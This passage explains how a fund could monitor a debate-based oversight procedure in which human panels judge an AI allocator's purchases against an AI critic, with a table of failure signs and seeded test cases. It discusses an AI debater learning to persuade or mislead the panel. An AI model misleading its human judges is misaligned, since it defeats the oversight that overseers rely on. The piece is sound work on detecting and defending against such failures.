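The last assumption is the hardest for a fund to meet. Since nobody knows which errors would get past the judges, Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, then ask how many it would take to cause a disaster. For a fund buying $20 billion grids, one may be enough. If 1% of the allocator's large purchases were disastrously wrong and nobody caught them, the chance of at least one such error in 40 purchases would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

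### Signs of failure in use

Once rulings count, the fund needs to notice when the procedure stops working. It can compare each year's hearings with the trial.

| Sign | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One side wins more and more often | The proposals have changed, or that side has learned to persuade this panel | Repeat the swap test on new files |
| Rulings cite no document | Members are rushing, or the file contains nothing to check | Return the ruling and ask for a source, or require more evidence from the allocator |
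| Objections multiply | The proposals are getting worse, or the critic is adding weak objections | Compare the share that panels uphold, then investigate the allocator or tighten the limit on claims |
| Members open fewer documents | They have too many cases or have come to trust one side | Hold fewer hearings and put more misread figures into test critiques |

A small change in the critic's win rate is weak evidence of a real change. If the critic won 20% of comparable cases in the trial, the fund should expect it to win about eight of 40 hearings a year, but anything from three to 13 wins could easily be chance. Seeded cases help to identify the cause of a larger increase. If the critic also starts winning more often against sound seeded files, it is probably misleading the panel. If it wins more often only against real proposals, the allocator may have got worse.

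Rulings that cite no document deserve attention even if the panel members were careful, because these may be the cases the panel is most likely to get wrong. For the two detective stories they judged least accurately, readers in Liu and colleagues' study mentioned physical evidence in only three of their written explanations.

The fund should decide in advance what would suspend binding rulings, such as the panel approving more than a set number of unsound seeded files in a year. During a suspension, the panel can keep hearing cases and giving advice while the fund repeats the trial.
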